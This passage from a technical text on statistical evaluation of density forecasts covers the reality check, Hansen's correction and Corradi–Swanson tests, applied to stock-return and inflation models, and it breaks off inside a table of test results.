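A different kind of combination did better. Mitchell and Hall first combined the point forecasts by regression, which gave the Bank a weight of 1.04 and NIESR −0.11. They then put a single normal density around the result, with a variance taken from the combined forecast's errors. Over the full sample its log score was −0.72, better than the Bank's −0.83, but this score benefited from hindsight because the variance came from the same errors used in the scoring. With weights and variances estimated only from earlier data, the combination scored −0.68, worse than the Bank's −0.61 over nearly the same quarters.

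Hall and Mitchell (2004), in *"Optimal" combination of density forecasts*, chose the weights directly by searching for the pool whose PITs were closest to uniform. They added a third forecast, a normal density centred on inflation five quarters earlier. The search gave a weight of 0.27 to the Bank, 0.73 to this naive benchmark and zero to NIESR. The benchmark was too narrow and the Bank's fans were too wide, so a mixture of the two had nearly uniform PITs. NIESR's fans were also too wide, so adding them to the mixture did not bring the PITs closer to uniform.

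## Eighty models of daily US stock returns

The UK comparison used 42 overlapping forecasts from two institutions. Daily stock returns allow thousands of non-overlapping forecasts, and researchers have proposed dozens of models for these returns. In *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007) evaluated 80 models of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indexes. With that many candidates, the top-scoring model's lead is partly luck. A Diebold-Mariano test of that model does not correct for this, so they used White's reality check, which accounts for the search across models.

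They included so many models in response to a survey by Poon and Granger. It had found most studies of volatility forecasts inconclusive, because each compared only a few models and might favour the one its authors had developed.

### Clustering, fat tails and skewness

Each model writes the day's return as y = μ + σz. Here μ is the expected return, σ is the volatility that the model computes from past returns, and z is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecast density at the outcome is f(z)/σ, where f is the density of the shock. A model therefore has two main parts, an equation for σ and a distribution for z. (For μ, all 80 models use the same small adjustment based on the previous day's shock.)

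The equation for σ is there because volatility clusters: large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction. The standard equation is GARCH, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity:

σ²ₜ = ω + αe²ₜ₋₁ + βσ²ₜ₋₁,

where e is the unexpected part of the return. Take ω = 0.01, α = 0.08 and β = 0.91, which give a long-run variance of 1. If volatility is 1% and the index falls by 4%, the next day's variance is 0.01 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.91 = 2.20, and volatility rises to 1.48%. The excess variance then shrinks by 1% a day, so half of it remains after 69 trading days.

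In GARCH, a rise and a fall of the same size have the same effect on volatility, but stock volatility increases more after a fall. The GJR model adds a term that applies only after falls. With a weight of 0.02 on every squared shock and a further 0.12 after a fall, a 4% fall raises volatility from 1% to 1.78%, while a 4% rise raises it only to 1.11%. EGARCH, APARCH and STGARCH model the same asymmetry in other ways. HYGARCH and CGARCH are symmetric, but the effect of a shock fades more slowly in them than in GARCH, a property called long memory. HYAPARCH combines asymmetry with long memory.

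The distribution of z matters because returns have fat tails even after a model allows for changing volatility. A move of more than five standard deviations happens about once in 1.7 million days under a normal distribution, but about once in 750 days under a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. The t distribution's log score is 6.0 higher than the normal's on a day with a move of exactly five standard deviations, and 0.16 lower on a day with a move of one standard deviation.

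Returns can also be skewed, with large falls more common than equally large rises. Five of the ten distributions are symmetric: the normal, Student t, generalised error, Laplace and double Weibull. The other five allow skewness: the skewed t, the inverse hyperbolic sine, a mixture of two normals, the double gamma and the Sargan density.

The data are 3,403 daily returns from January 1990 to June 2003. Bao and colleagues estimated each model by maximum likelihood on a rolling window of 1,703 days, which gave them 1,700 one-day-ahead forecasts. For 80 models, that is 136,000 estimations per index.

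### Testing the best of 79 competitors

The benchmark is GARCH with normal shocks, which Bao and colleagues describe as the most common combination in empirical work. Call it model 0. The score difference for competitor k is

dₖₜ = ln fₖ(yₜ) − ln f₀(yₜ),

so a positive value favours the competitor. If 79 competitors were all exactly as good as the benchmark and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would beat it at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁷⁹, or 98%. The one-sided critical value for the best of them would have to rise from 1.64 to about 3.2. But these 79 models produce similar forecasts, so their results are strongly correlated and 3.2 is too strict.

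White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, works out how strict the test should be from the data. The null hypothesis is that no competitor is better than the benchmark:

H₀: max E[dₖ] ≤ 0, over k = 1, …, 79.

With P forecasts, the statistic is the largest scaled average, V = max √P d̄ₖ. In large samples V behaves like the largest of 79 correlated normal variables, a distribution with no convenient formula. White approximates it with the stationary bootstrap, a block bootstrap with blocks of random length:

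1. Pick one of the P days at random.
2. With probability q, jump to a new random day. Otherwise take the next day, going back to the first day after the last. Repeat until the resample has P days. The blocks of consecutive days have an average length of 1/q, which preserves short-run dependence.
3. Using the same resampled days for every competitor, compute each new average d̄*ₖ and then V* = max √P (d̄*ₖ − d̄ₖ).
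4. Repeat several hundred times. The p-value is the share of V* values that exceed V.

Using the same days for every competitor preserves the correlations between models. Subtracting d̄ₖ in step 3 imposes the null hypothesis, because it centres every competitor's bootstrap average at zero. The bootstrap only resamples score differences already computed, so it doesn't require re-estimating any model.

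White used 3,654 regressions for daily S&P 500 returns to show how much the search can matter. Each regression used three of 29 technical trading indicators. The best one had a smaller squared forecast error than a constant forecast. Its p-value was 0.11 when it was tested as if it were the only candidate, and 0.37 when the test accounted for the search.

The reality check accounts only for the models in the set, not for any that other researchers have already tried and discarded on the same data. This is a limited concern here because the main asymmetric volatility models appeared between 1991 and 1994, before the forecasts begin in September 1996.

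### How poor competitors weaken the test

Step 3 treats every competitor as exactly as good as the benchmark. When a competitor is much worse, this assumption is false and makes the test too conservative.

Suppose competitor A has a scaled average √P d̄ of 2 with a standard error of 1. Tested alone, it has a p-value of 0.023. Suppose an unrelated competitor B, with a scaled average of −20 and a standard error of 3, is then added to the test. B is clearly worse than the benchmark, but the bootstrap centres its distribution at zero, so B's draws exceed 2 about a quarter of the time and the joint p-value rises to 0.27. Adding bad models to the set can therefore keep the test from detecting a good one.

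Peter Hansen's correction, which he published in 2005, leaves clearly poor models where they are. In the version that Bao and colleagues used, step 3 does not re-centre a competitor if

d̄ₖ ≤ −¼ P^(−1/4) × (standard error of √P d̄ₖ).

With 1,700 forecasts, this applies to competitors whose t-statistic is below −1.6. B's t-statistic is −6.7, so its bootstrap averages stay near −20 and never determine the maximum, and the p-value returns to 0.023.

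Hansen's full test also divides each average by its standard error, a step that Bao and colleagues omitted. This step matters for noisy models that are only slightly worse than the benchmark. If B's scaled average were −3, its t-statistic would be −1, the correction would leave B in, and the p-value would again be 0.27. Dividing by the standard errors would reduce the p-value to 0.045.

### Why estimation error drops out

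The models' parameters are estimates, and the bootstrap above ignores their sampling error. Let θ* be the pseudo-true parameters of the competitor and the benchmark together, and θ̂ their estimates from R observations. Then approximately

√P d̄(θ̂) = √P d̄(θ*) + √(P/R) × D × √R(θ̂ − θ*),

where D is the expected slope of the score difference with respect to the parameters, taken at θ*. The factor √R(θ̂ − θ*) settles into a stable distribution as R grows, so it doesn't vanish. The second term is negligible if P is small relative to R, or if D is zero. Here P/R is 1,700/1,703, so everything depends on D.

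D consists of the slope of E[ln fₖ] with respect to the competitor's parameters and the slope of −E[ln f₀] with respect to the benchmark's. The expected log score peaks at the pseudo-true parameters, so both slopes are zero. Kenneth West's condition that D = 0 therefore holds even when both models are wrong.

Estimation error still has a second-order effect on the log score. A correct model with k parameters loses on average about k/(2R) per forecast, which is 0.0018 for six parameters and a window of R = 1,703 days. The comparison includes this loss, which puts models with more parameters at a disadvantage.

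The condition fails when researchers estimate models by one criterion and judge them by another. Suppose returns have fat tails, and a researcher fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood but scores it on the probability it gave to falls of more than 2%. The pseudo-true variance generally gives the wrong probability for such falls, so a slightly different variance would score better, and D is not zero. White shows that the bootstrap then needs an extra term for estimation error. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews ways to construct valid critical values in this case.

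With a rolling window, each estimate is a function of the latest R returns, and White points out that this also removes the estimation problem. The null hypothesis then concerns forecasts with their estimation noise included, as in his test with Giacomini. Bao and colleagues used a rolling window and the log score, so both justifications apply to their test.

### The results

On the S&P 500, both the reality check and Hansen's correction reject the null hypothesis with a p-value of 0.007. The best model combines APARCH volatility with a mixture of two normals. Its average loss (the negative log score) is 1.6030, against 1.6437 for the benchmark. The gap of 0.0407 means its density at the outcome was about 4% higher on a typical day. Over 1,700 days, its total log score is about 69 higher.

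On the NASDAQ, the best model is EGARCH with a skewed t distribution, which has a loss of 2.0080 against 2.0298. Its total lead is 37 log points. The p-value is 0.145 by White's method and 0.097 with Hansen's correction, so neither result is significant at the 5% level.

The difference between the two indexes is partly due to the poor competitors. Only 6 of the 79 competitors had a higher loss than the benchmark on the S&P 500, so Hansen's correction had little to remove, but 33 did on the NASDAQ. Some of those 33 losses look like the result of estimation problems. With a mixture of normals, the NASDAQ loss is 2.0087 under APARCH and 2.0530 under HYAPARCH, although the two volatility equations give nearly identical losses with a normal or Student t distribution. A few days of very poor forecasts or failed estimations could produce such a jump, and they would also make the model's score differences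 very noisy. Hansen's correction is least likely to remove noisy models, which can then inflate the p-value, so the NASDAQ figures probably understate the evidence against the benchmark.

The table gives losses for five of the ten distributions on the S&P 500, along with the PIT-based KLIC of each distribution under GARCH.

| Distribution | Loss, GARCH | Loss, CGARCH | Loss, APARCH | PIT-based KLIC, GARCH |
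|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.6437 | 1.6397 | 1.6135 | 0.0277 |
| Student t | 1.6288 | 1.6255 | 1.6067 | 0.0104 |
| Skewed t | 1.6280 | 1.6249 | 1.6061 | 0.0581 |
| Mixture of two normals | 1.6303 | 1.6274 | 1.6030 | 0.0068 |
| Laplace | 1.6564 | 1.6545 | 1.6405 | 0.0363 |

Most of the improvement comes from asymmetric volatility. Replacing GARCH with APARCH while keeping the normal distribution gains 51 log points over the sample, compared with 25 from replacing the normal with a Student t while keeping GARCH. The Laplace distribution also has fat tails, but it does worse than the normal because the rest of its shape fits the returns poorly.

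Bao and colleagues conclude that skewness, asymmetric volatility and long memory are important features of stock returns. The reality check shows only that at least one model in the set beats normal-GARCH, so it doesn't test these features individually. The losses support asymmetry strongly and the other two less so. On the S&P 500, going from the Student t to the skewed t under APARCH gains about one log point in 1,700 days, though the mixture gains six. On the NASDAQ, the skewed t gains eight under EGARCH. Long memory helps symmetric models, but adding it to APARCH (which gives HYAPARCH) changes the S&P 500 loss by 0.0005 or less for the normal and Student t, and increases it for the mixture.

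### Eighty rejected models

Bao and colleagues also tested each model on its own with their more flexible version of Berkowitz's test, which fits a normal density multiplied by the square of a polynomial to the transformed PITs. All 80 models fail at the 5% level on both indexes, with the highest p-value at 0.0084 on the S&P 500 and 0.0149 on the NASDAQ.

These rejections reflect the large sample as much as the quality of the models. The smallest PIT-based KLIC on the S&P 500 is 0.0056, for a mixture of normals with CGARCH. The Bank of England's fan charts had a KLIC of 0.14, 25 times larger, but a similar p-value because there were only 42 of them. The p-values are also somewhat too small, since Bao and colleagues used the data to choose the order of the polynomial and then treated it as fixed. Neither problem affects a ranking of the models by log score.

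On the S&P 500, the skewed t has one of the worst PIT-based KLICs but one of the best log scores. It shares a GARCH equation with the Student t and has almost the same log score, so the two must use nearly the same information. This rules out one explanation for such conflicts that applied to the UK fan charts, that a PIT-based KLIC leaves out information the forecast failed to use.

The size of the skewed t's PIT-based KLIC is also suspicious. A PIT-based KLIC equals the gain in average log score from reshaping the forecasts to correct their miscalibration on the same data. This correction would lower the Student t's loss from 1.6288 to 1.6184 and the skewed t's from 1.6280 to 1.5699, far below the best of the 80 models. Reshaping can't improve two nearly identical forecasts by such different amounts. The most likely explanation is a numerical fault in the skewed t's PITs or in the density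 fitted to them, and the log score is the better guide to this model.

### Which models are as good as the best?

A rejection by the reality check does not show which competitors are truly better than the benchmark, or whether the winner is better than the runner-up. On the S&P 500, the mixture of normals has a loss of 1.6030 with APARCH and 1.6042 with EGARCH, a total difference of two log points over the whole sample. The choice of benchmark is also somewhat arbitrary.

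In 2011, Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published the model confidence set, a method for comparing models without a benchmark. It starts with all the models and tests whether they have equal expected loss, using bootstrap critical values. If the test rejects, the researcher drops the model with the worst standardised loss and tests the rest, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. At the 5% level, the remaining set contains the best model with a probability of at least 95% in large samples.

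Repeated testing does not weaken this guarantee. In large samples, the procedure drops clearly worse models before any of the best. Once only equally good models remain, the next test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting equal performance, and the procedure ends if it doesn't reject. A short or noisy sample produces a large set, so the size of the set shows how well the models can be told apart with the data. However, a bad model may survive because its losses are too erratic for the test to exclude it.

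Bao and Lee (2006), in *Asymmetric Predictive Abilities of Nonlinear Models for Stock Returns*, used a simpler method for a similar purpose. They ran the reality check nine times, using each of nine models as the benchmark in turn.

Their models all use GARCH volatility and normal shocks but differ in the expected return μ. The simplest sets μ to zero every day, so past returns don't help predict the next one. The others include a model with a constant μ, linear models, a neural network, a polynomial in the last two returns, and two models that switch between regimes. The S&P 500 data and the 1,700 forecasts cover the same period as in the 80-model comparison.

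Before forecasting, they used a test by Yongmiao Hong to check whether the mean return depends in any way on past returns. The statistic was above 17, against a 5% critical value of 1.65, while the ordinary correlations with past returns were insignificant. Part of the 17 may have nothing to do with the mean, because the critical value assumes that returns are independent over time, and volatility clustering violates that assumption. The result may therefore be weaker evidence of nonlinear predictability than it would be if returns were otherwise independent.

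The predictability found in sample doesn't show up out of sample. With a fixed specification for the transformed PITs, the zero-mean model has the smallest PIT-based KLIC, at 0.0132, and a p-value of 0.98 when used as the benchmark. The polynomial model has the largest, at 0.0346, but its p-value is 0.07, and none of the nine models is rejected at the 5% level when the test covers the whole density. The results therefore don't rule out a small gain from modelling the mean.

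One could expect only a small gain from modeling the mean of daily returns. If a model could predict 0.5% of their variance, its average log score would rise by about 0.0025, or four log points over 1,700 days. By comparison, allowing for asymmetric volatility raised the total log score by 51 points.

The choice of loss also adds noise to the comparison. Bao and Lee used PIT-based KLICs, which depend on how flexible a density the researcher fits to the transformed PITs. Three ways of choosing that flexibility gave the zero-mean model KLICs of 0.0132, 0.0196 and 0.0247. Under the Akaike criterion, the constant-mean model came out ahead with 0.0231, but its density used a third-order polynomial and the zero-mean model's used an eighth-order one. A higher-order polynomial picks up more error in any forecast, which raises the KLIC. Bao and colleagues later recommended the log score for comparisons,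 partly because it doesn't require fitting this density. Bao and Lee also found that several models improved forecasts in the right tail of the distribution (large rises), but not in the left.

### Densities from option prices

All the models so far learn from past returns. Option prices offer a second source of information because they reflect traders' current expectations. A call option gives the right to buy at a set price, the strike. Buying one call with a strike just below 100, selling two at 100 and buying one just above 100 pays off only if the price ends near 100, so the cost of this package measures the probability the market attaches to that outcome. Repeating the calculation at every strike gives a whole density.

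This density is called risk-neutral because it is derived from option prices as if investors didn't mind risk. But investors pay extra for protection against a fall, so the density tends to put too much probability on losses.

Crisóstomo and Couso (2017), in *Financial density forecasts*, compared five option-implied densities for the IBEX 35, the main Spanish stock index, with ten based on its past returns. They made 254 non-overlapping forecasts from 1995 to 2016, each 28 days ahead. The table shows the total log score of eight of the 15 densities, relative to that of a lognormal density fitted to the latest six months of returns. The last column shows whether each density passed all three of their tests on the transformed PITs at the 5% level.

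| Density | Source | Gain in log points | Passes all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance Gamma (many small jumps, few large) | Options | 31.3 | Yes |
| GJR with resampled past shocks | Five years of returns | 28.7 | Yes |
| Taken directly from option prices | Options | 27.7 | No |
| Heston (random volatility) | Options | 26.8 | No |
| GARCH, normal shocks | Five years of returns | 26.3 | Yes |
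| Bates (random volatility and jumps) | Options | 24.0 | Yes |
| Lognormal with current implied volatility | Options | 21.5 | No |
| GARCH, Student t shocks | Five years of returns | 19.4 | No |

Crisóstomo and Couso conclude that option-implied densities contain more information than historical ones. The simplest option-implied density, which uses a single volatility figure, supports this conclusion by beating eight of the ten historical densities. The evidence is thin for the best densities, because the best option-implied density leads the best historical one by only 2.5 log points in 254 months. One extreme month could reverse that lead, and they don't test their log-score ranking for significance. A reality check with the GJR model as benchmark would be the natural next step.

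The risk premium is visible in the PITs. For all five option-implied densities, the transformed PITs have a positive mean, between 0.11 and 0.22, so the index tended to end higher in the forecast distribution than it would have if the densities were correct.

Four of the 15 monthly densities pass all three tests, while all 80 daily US models fail theirs, but the monthly densities are not necessarily better. With 254 forecasts, the best S&P 500 model's PIT-based KLIC of 0.0056 would have given a likelihood ratio statistic of 2.8 instead of 19, far too small to reject the model.

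The Student t clearly beat the normal on daily S&P 500 returns, but here it loses by seven log points with the same GARCH equation. Crisóstomo and Couso estimated the volatility parameters with a normal likelihood and then set the degrees of freedom to match the kurtosis of the shocks. West's condition fails in this case because they did not choose the parameters with the log score used to evaluate the forecasts. But estimating all the parameters jointly did not improve their forecasts, so the two-step method is probably not the main cause of the loss. Over a month, about twenty daily shocks add up and their fat tails partly average out, so the Student t has less advantage over the normal.

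The obvious improvement is to remove the risk premium from the option-implied density. Crisóstomo (2020), in *Estimating real-world probabilities*, first adjusts the density for investors' risk aversion, which moves probability from low prices to high ones. He then corrects for optimism, overconfidence and exaggerated fear of extreme outcomes, using changes in implied volatility, trading volume and the skewness of the option-implied density. All the inputs are available on the forecast date. With data from 1994 to 2017, the second correction improved the forecasts in all 15 combinations of model and risk preference he tried. These combinations share the same outcomes and correction, so they are much weaker evidence than 15 independent tests would be.

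## Corradi and Swanson's tests and US inflation

The fan-chart and stock-return comparisons scored each forecast by its density at the outcome. Corradi and Swanson (2004), in *Predictive Density and Conditional Confidence Interval Accuracy Tests*, compare distribution functions instead. Their measure extends mean squared error from a single number to a whole distribution, and it lets the researcher decide which outcomes matter most. However, estimation error no longer drops out, so the test needs a special bootstrap. They apply it to monthly US inflation, but the example's published figures are inconsistent with one another.

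### Squared error for a whole distribution

Let F₀(u) be the true probability, given the predictors, that the next value is at or below a threshold u. Let Fᵢ(u) be the probability that model i gives at its pseudo-true parameters. The error of model i is

∫ E[(Fᵢ(u) − F₀(u))²] w(u) du.

The expectation averages the squared gap between the two probabilities over the possible values of the predictors. The integral then averages over thresholds, with nonnegative weights w(u) that integrate to 1. A researcher interested in high inflation can put all the weight on thresholds above 4%.

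If the true density is N(0, 1) and the forecast is N(0.5, 1), the two distribution functions differ most at u = 0.25, by 0.197. With a weight of 1 at every threshold, the squared difference integrates to 0.070, while the KLIC is 0.125. A weight of 1 everywhere doesn't integrate to 1, but spreading the weight evenly between −4 and 4 divides the total by 8 and leaves the ranking of forecasts practically unchanged. The integral and the KLIC are in different units, so only their rankings of forecasts are comparable.

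F₀ is unknown, as it was for the KLIC, and again it cancels. Let 1{y ≤ u} be an indicator that equals 1 if the outcome is at or below u and 0 otherwise. Then

1{y ≤ u} − Fᵢ(u) = [1{y ≤ u} − F₀(u)] − [Fᵢ(u) − F₀(u)].

Given the predictors, the first bracket averages zero, because the indicator equals 1 with probability F₀(u). The second bracket is a fixed number once the predictors are known, so the product of the two also averages zero. Squaring both sides and taking expectations gives

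E[(1{y ≤ u} − Fᵢ(u))²] = E[(1{y ≤ u} − F₀(u))²] + E[(Fᵢ(u) − F₀(u))²].

The first term on the right is the same for every model, so it cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's. In the example at u = 0, the forecast probability is 0.309 and the true probability is 0.5. The indicator loss is (1 − 0.309)² half the time and 0.309² the other half, which averages 0.287. This is the sum of 0.25 of unavoidable noise and 0.037, the squared gap between the two probabilities.

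Adding up the indicator loss over all thresholds gives the CRPS, and adding it up with weights w(u) gives the threshold-weighted CRPS. Corradi and Swanson's loss is the threshold-weighted CRPS, though they don't use either name. In the example, the expected CRPS is 0.564 for the true density and 0.634 for the forecast, and the difference is the 0.070 found above. The score remains proper for any weights chosen before the outcomes are known.

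### A benchmark and its competitors

Let model 1 be the benchmark and models 2 to n its competitors. The loss of model i at threshold u in period t is

Lᵢₜ(u) = (1{yₜ ≤ u} − F̂ᵢₜ(u))²,

where the hat means that the parameters come from data before period t. With P forecasts, the statistic for competitor k is

Sₖ = (1/√P) Σₜ ∫ [L₁ₜ(u) − Lₖₜ(u)] w(u) du,

and the test uses the largest of them, S = max Sₖ. A positive value favours the competitor. The null hypothesis is that no competitor is closer to the truth than the benchmark:

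H₀: max over k of ∫ E[(F₁(u) − F₀(u))² − (Fₖ(u) − F₀(u))²] w(u) du ≤ 0.

This test has the same design as White's reality check, with a new loss. Like the reality check, it becomes conservative when some competitors are clearly poor, and Corradi and Swanson point to Hansen's correction as one remedy. The researcher keeps the benchmark unless the test rejects. After a rejection, Corradi and Swanson suggest a follow-up procedure, such as one that controls the share of false rejections, to find which competitors are responsible.

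A second version concerns a single range of outcomes. (They call it a confidence interval, although the range is fixed in advance.) Model i gives the range from a to b the probability pᵢ = Fᵢ(b) − Fᵢ(a), and the statistic becomes

Sₖ = (1/√P) Σₜ [(1{a ≤ yₜ ≤ b} − p₁ₜ)² − (1{a ≤ yₜ ≤ b} − pₖₜ)²].

Comparing models on a single range can require a lot of data. Suppose the true probability is always 40%, and one model gives 30% while the other gives 45%. The second model has half the error, but its average advantage is only 0.0075 per forecast, and the loss difference has a standard deviation of 0.147. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,000 independent forecasts to detect the difference with 80% power. A researcher who looks only at whether each outcome falls in one range discards most of the information in the observation.

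### Why estimation error stays in

In the comparison of stock-return models, estimation error dropped out because Bao and colleagues estimated and judged the models by the same criterion. Corradi and Swanson estimate by maximum likelihood and judge by squared error. How much estimation error matters at threshold u depends on

E[∇Fᵢ(u) × (1{y ≤ u} − Fᵢ(u))],

where ∇Fᵢ(u) is the slope of the model's probability with respect to its parameters. If the model is correct given its predictors, the second factor averages zero whatever the predictors are, and the whole expression is zero. For a misspecified model it generally isn't.

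Suppose returns are normal with variance 0.5 on 90% of days and 5.5 on the other 10%, so that the overall variance is 1. Maximum likelihood fits a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The normal distribution with the lowest expected CRPS has a standard deviation of about 0.80, because the CRPS gives less weight to the rare large moves. The expected CRPS therefore has a nonzero slope at the maximum likelihood value, so a small error in the estimated standard deviation raises or lowers the loss in proportion.

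The size of this effect depends on the sample split. With recursive estimation, estimation error contributes variance proportional to 2[1 − (R/P) ln(1 + P/R)]. This factor is 0.61 when P = R and approaches zero as P becomes small relative to R. With rolling estimation, the factor is 0.67 when P = R. Estimating the parameters by minimising the same weighted loss would remove the effect.

In large samples each Sₖ is approximately normal around its expected value, with a variance that depends on the autocorrelation of the data, how each model is misspecified and the estimation error. S is the largest of the Sₖ, which are correlated. No table of critical values could cover every case, so Corradi and Swanson use a block bootstrap.

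### The bootstrap and its two corrections

The procedure has four steps.

1. Pair each outcome with its predictors. Draw blocks of l consecutive pairs at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original.
2. Re-estimate every model on the new series at every forecast date, using the same recursive or rolling scheme as before, with a correction to the estimates.
3. Compute the loss differences over the last P periods of the new series, and subtract from each the average loss difference over the whole original sample.
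4. Integrate over thresholds, take the largest value over the competitors, and repeat many times. The test rejects if S exceeds the chosen percentile of these values.

The correction in step 2 is the main innovation. Recursive estimation uses early observations in every estimate and late ones in only a few, while rolling estimation uses observations in the middle of the sample most. Randomly drawn blocks do not preserve these patterns, because any block can land anywhere in the new series.

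The simplest case is a model whose only parameter is a mean. The estimate at date t, μ̂ₜ, is the average of all observations so far. Averages of the resampled data are centred on the full-sample mean, ȳ, so they differ from μ̂ₜ systematically as well as by chance. Suppose there are 600 independent observations with variance 1, the first estimate uses the first 300, and their mean is one standard error (0.08) higher than that of the other 300. The bootstrap version of the estimation error, summed over the P forecasts and divided by √P, then has a bias of −0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The bias can be positive or negative, depending on the sample, and it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Subtracting ȳ − μ̂ₜ from each resampled average removes it.

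For a general model, the correction works on the slope of the log-likelihood. The original estimate θ̂ₜ makes the average slope zero over its own estimation window but not over the full sample. Corradi and Swanson therefore define the resampled estimate θ̃ₜ by

average slope at θ̃ₜ over the resampled window = average slope at θ̂ₜ over the full original sample.

For the mean, this gives the subtraction above. If θ̂ₜ were estimated on the full sample, the right-hand side would be zero and the ordinary bootstrap would work.

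Step 3 makes this subtraction because the resampled periods come from the whole sample, so their losses are centred on the whole-sample average. A standard bootstrap would instead subtract the original statistic, which covers only the last P periods. The correction is necessary even when P is so small relative to R that the researcher can skip the re-estimation.

*Predictive Density Accuracy Tests* (Corradi and Swanson, 2004), an earlier draft of the same work, simulated an early version of the correction to the estimates. The simulations measured how often 90% confidence intervals for an autoregressive coefficient contained its true value. With a coefficient of 0.4, 1,600 observations and blocks of 30, the rolling intervals contained it in 87% of simulations with the correction and 77% without. The recursive intervals contained it in 90% and 85%, respectively.

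Block length mattered more than the correction. With blocks of 4, none of the 500 simulated intervals contained the true coefficient of 0.4. With a true coefficient of 0.8, rolling estimation and the correction, coverage rose from 26% for blocks of 15 to 80% for blocks of 60. This is probably because each join between blocks breaks the link between neighbouring observations, which pulls the resampled coefficient towards zero. Resampling each outcome together with its predictors, as in step 1, avoids this bias. The draft's simulations cover only the parameter estimates, not the performance of the comparison test itself.

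### Testing one model that leaves something out

The same bootstrap also works for testing a single model. The usual PIT tests require the PITs to be independent as well as uniform, which holds only if the model uses all the relevant past information. In their 2005 handbook chapter, Corradi and Swanson test the weaker condition that the model is correct given the predictors it uses. A model can meet this condition and still be dynamically misspecified, meaning that more lags would improve it.

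Their example is a model that conditions on one lag when the truth depends on two. Let the truth be

yₜ = 0.3yₜ₋₁ + 0.5yₜ₋₂ + eₜ, with eₜ drawn from N(0, 1).

If only yₜ₋₁ is known, the correct forecast is N(0.6yₜ₋₁, 1.33), and its PITs are uniform. But neighbouring forecast errors have a correlation of −0.30. With 100 observations, this alone adds about 9 to Berkowitz's statistic, whose 5% critical value is 7.81. A test designed to detect dependence will therefore tend to reject the model, although the normal distribution and the coefficient of 0.6 are both correct.

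A test that checks only uniformity also rejects a correct forecast too often if its critical values assume independence. Beyond the first lag, the correlations between errors are mostly positive and outweigh the negative ones, so over a long sample the average error has three times the variance it would have if the errors were independent. The share of PITs below any given value therefore varies more around its expected level than it would under independence.

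Corradi and Swanson's first statistic measures the largest departure from uniformity,

V₁ = max over r of |(1/√P) Σₜ (1{zₜ ≤ r} − r)|,

where zₜ is the PIT. They take its critical values from the block bootstrap, which preserves the autocorrelation. Simulating new data from the fitted model would not do, because the model doesn't contain the second lag and its simulated PITs would be independent.

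V₁ ignores whether the forecast uses its predictors well. Recall the analyst who sees one of two shocks in advance, and her colleague who forecasts N(0, 2). If the test's list of predictors includes the shock x, the colleague's forecast is wrong given that list, but its PITs are still uniform. The second statistic, an extension of a test by Donald Andrews, looks for such errors:

V₂ = max over u and v of |(1/√P) Σₜ (1{yₜ ≤ u} − F̂ₜ(u)) × 1{xₜ ≤ v}|.

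At u = v = 0 the average of the terms for the colleague's forecast is 0.125, because low values of x go with low outcomes. V₂ therefore grows with the square root of the sample size, and the test eventually rejects. With many predictors, searching over all combinations of u and v takes a lot of computation, so researchers evaluate the statistic only at the observed values.

Two alternatives in the handbook chapter avoid the bootstrap. Jushan Bai transforms the PIT statistic so that estimation error cancels and critical values can be tabulated, but these values are invalid when the model omits lags. Yongmiao Hong and Haitao Li compare the joint density of pairs of PITs with that of independent uniform variables. Their statistic is standard normal in large samples, but the user must choose a smoothing parameter, and a model with missing lags counts as misspecified.

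Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan, in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities* (2019), change the null hypothesis in another way. Corradi and Swanson test the model at its pseudo-true parameters, so their bootstrap must reproduce the effect of estimation error. Rossi and Sekhposyan test the forecast at its estimated parameters, with an estimation window of fixed length, which makes estimation error part of what they test. For one-step forecasts, the PITs are uniform and independent under this null, so a standard Kolmogorov critical value applies (about 1.36 at the 5% level).

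For the same forecast, one of the two nulls can be true and the other false. Suppose outcomes are independent and normal, and a forecaster issues a normal density with the mean and standard deviation of the latest 20 observations. The normal model is correct, so Corradi and Swanson's null is true. But the forecasts are too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in the two estimates. About 7% of outcomes land outside the central 95% range, so Rossi and Sekhposyan's null is false. A Student t density with 19 degrees of freedom, widened by 2.5%, would have uniform PITs. Testing Corradi and Swanson's null helps in deciding whether to keep the normal assumption, but anyone who relies on the published probabilities needs a test of Rossi and Sekhposyan's.

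### Four comparisons of US inflation models

The 2006 journal article and the handbook chapter contain the same illustration of the comparison test. The data are 600 monthly observations from January 1954 to December 2003. Inflation is the 12-month change in the logarithm of the consumer price index. Corradi and Swanson used the first 300 months for the initial estimates and made one-month-ahead forecasts for the other 300, re-estimating recursively.

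An autoregression (AR) predicts inflation from its own past values. A second model (ARX) adds the unemployment rate, as in a simple Phillips curve. Each model has either normal errors or Student t errors with five degrees of freedom. Two standard criteria, SIC and AIC, select the number of lags from the first 300 months. SIC, which penalises extra lags more heavily, selected one lag of inflation, while AIC selected three. Both selected one lag of unemployment.

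The table converts the published mean squared errors to percentage points. The density loss is the sum of the 300 losses divided by √300, averaged over 100 equally spaced thresholds between the lowest and highest inflation rates.

| Model | Root mean squared error (points) | Density loss, normal | Density loss, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR, 1 lag (SIC) | 2.89 | 1.801 | 1.848 |
| ARX, 1 lag (SIC) | 0.69 | 2.011 | 1.933 |
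| AR, 3 lags (AIC) | 0.29 | 2.177 | 2.112 |
| ARX, 3 lags (AIC) | 0.29 | 2.172 | 2.108 |

Corradi and Swanson ran four tests, each comparing a benchmark with three competitors. They report percentiles of 100 bootstrap statistics instead of p-values. The critical values below are 90th percentiles that allow for estimation error, and the ranges cover block lengths from 3 to 20 months.

| Models compared | Benchmark | Best competitor | S | 10% critical value | p-value |
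|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR and ARX, lags by SIC | AR, normal | AR, Student t | −0.046 | 0.217 to 0.384 | Above 0.5 |
| AR and ARX, lags by AIC | AR, normal | ARX, Student t | 0.069 | −0.001 to 0.004 | Below 0.1 |
| AR only, SIC and AIC | AR, 1 lag, normal | AR, 1 lag, Student t | −0.046 | 0.256 to 0.388 | Above 0.5 |
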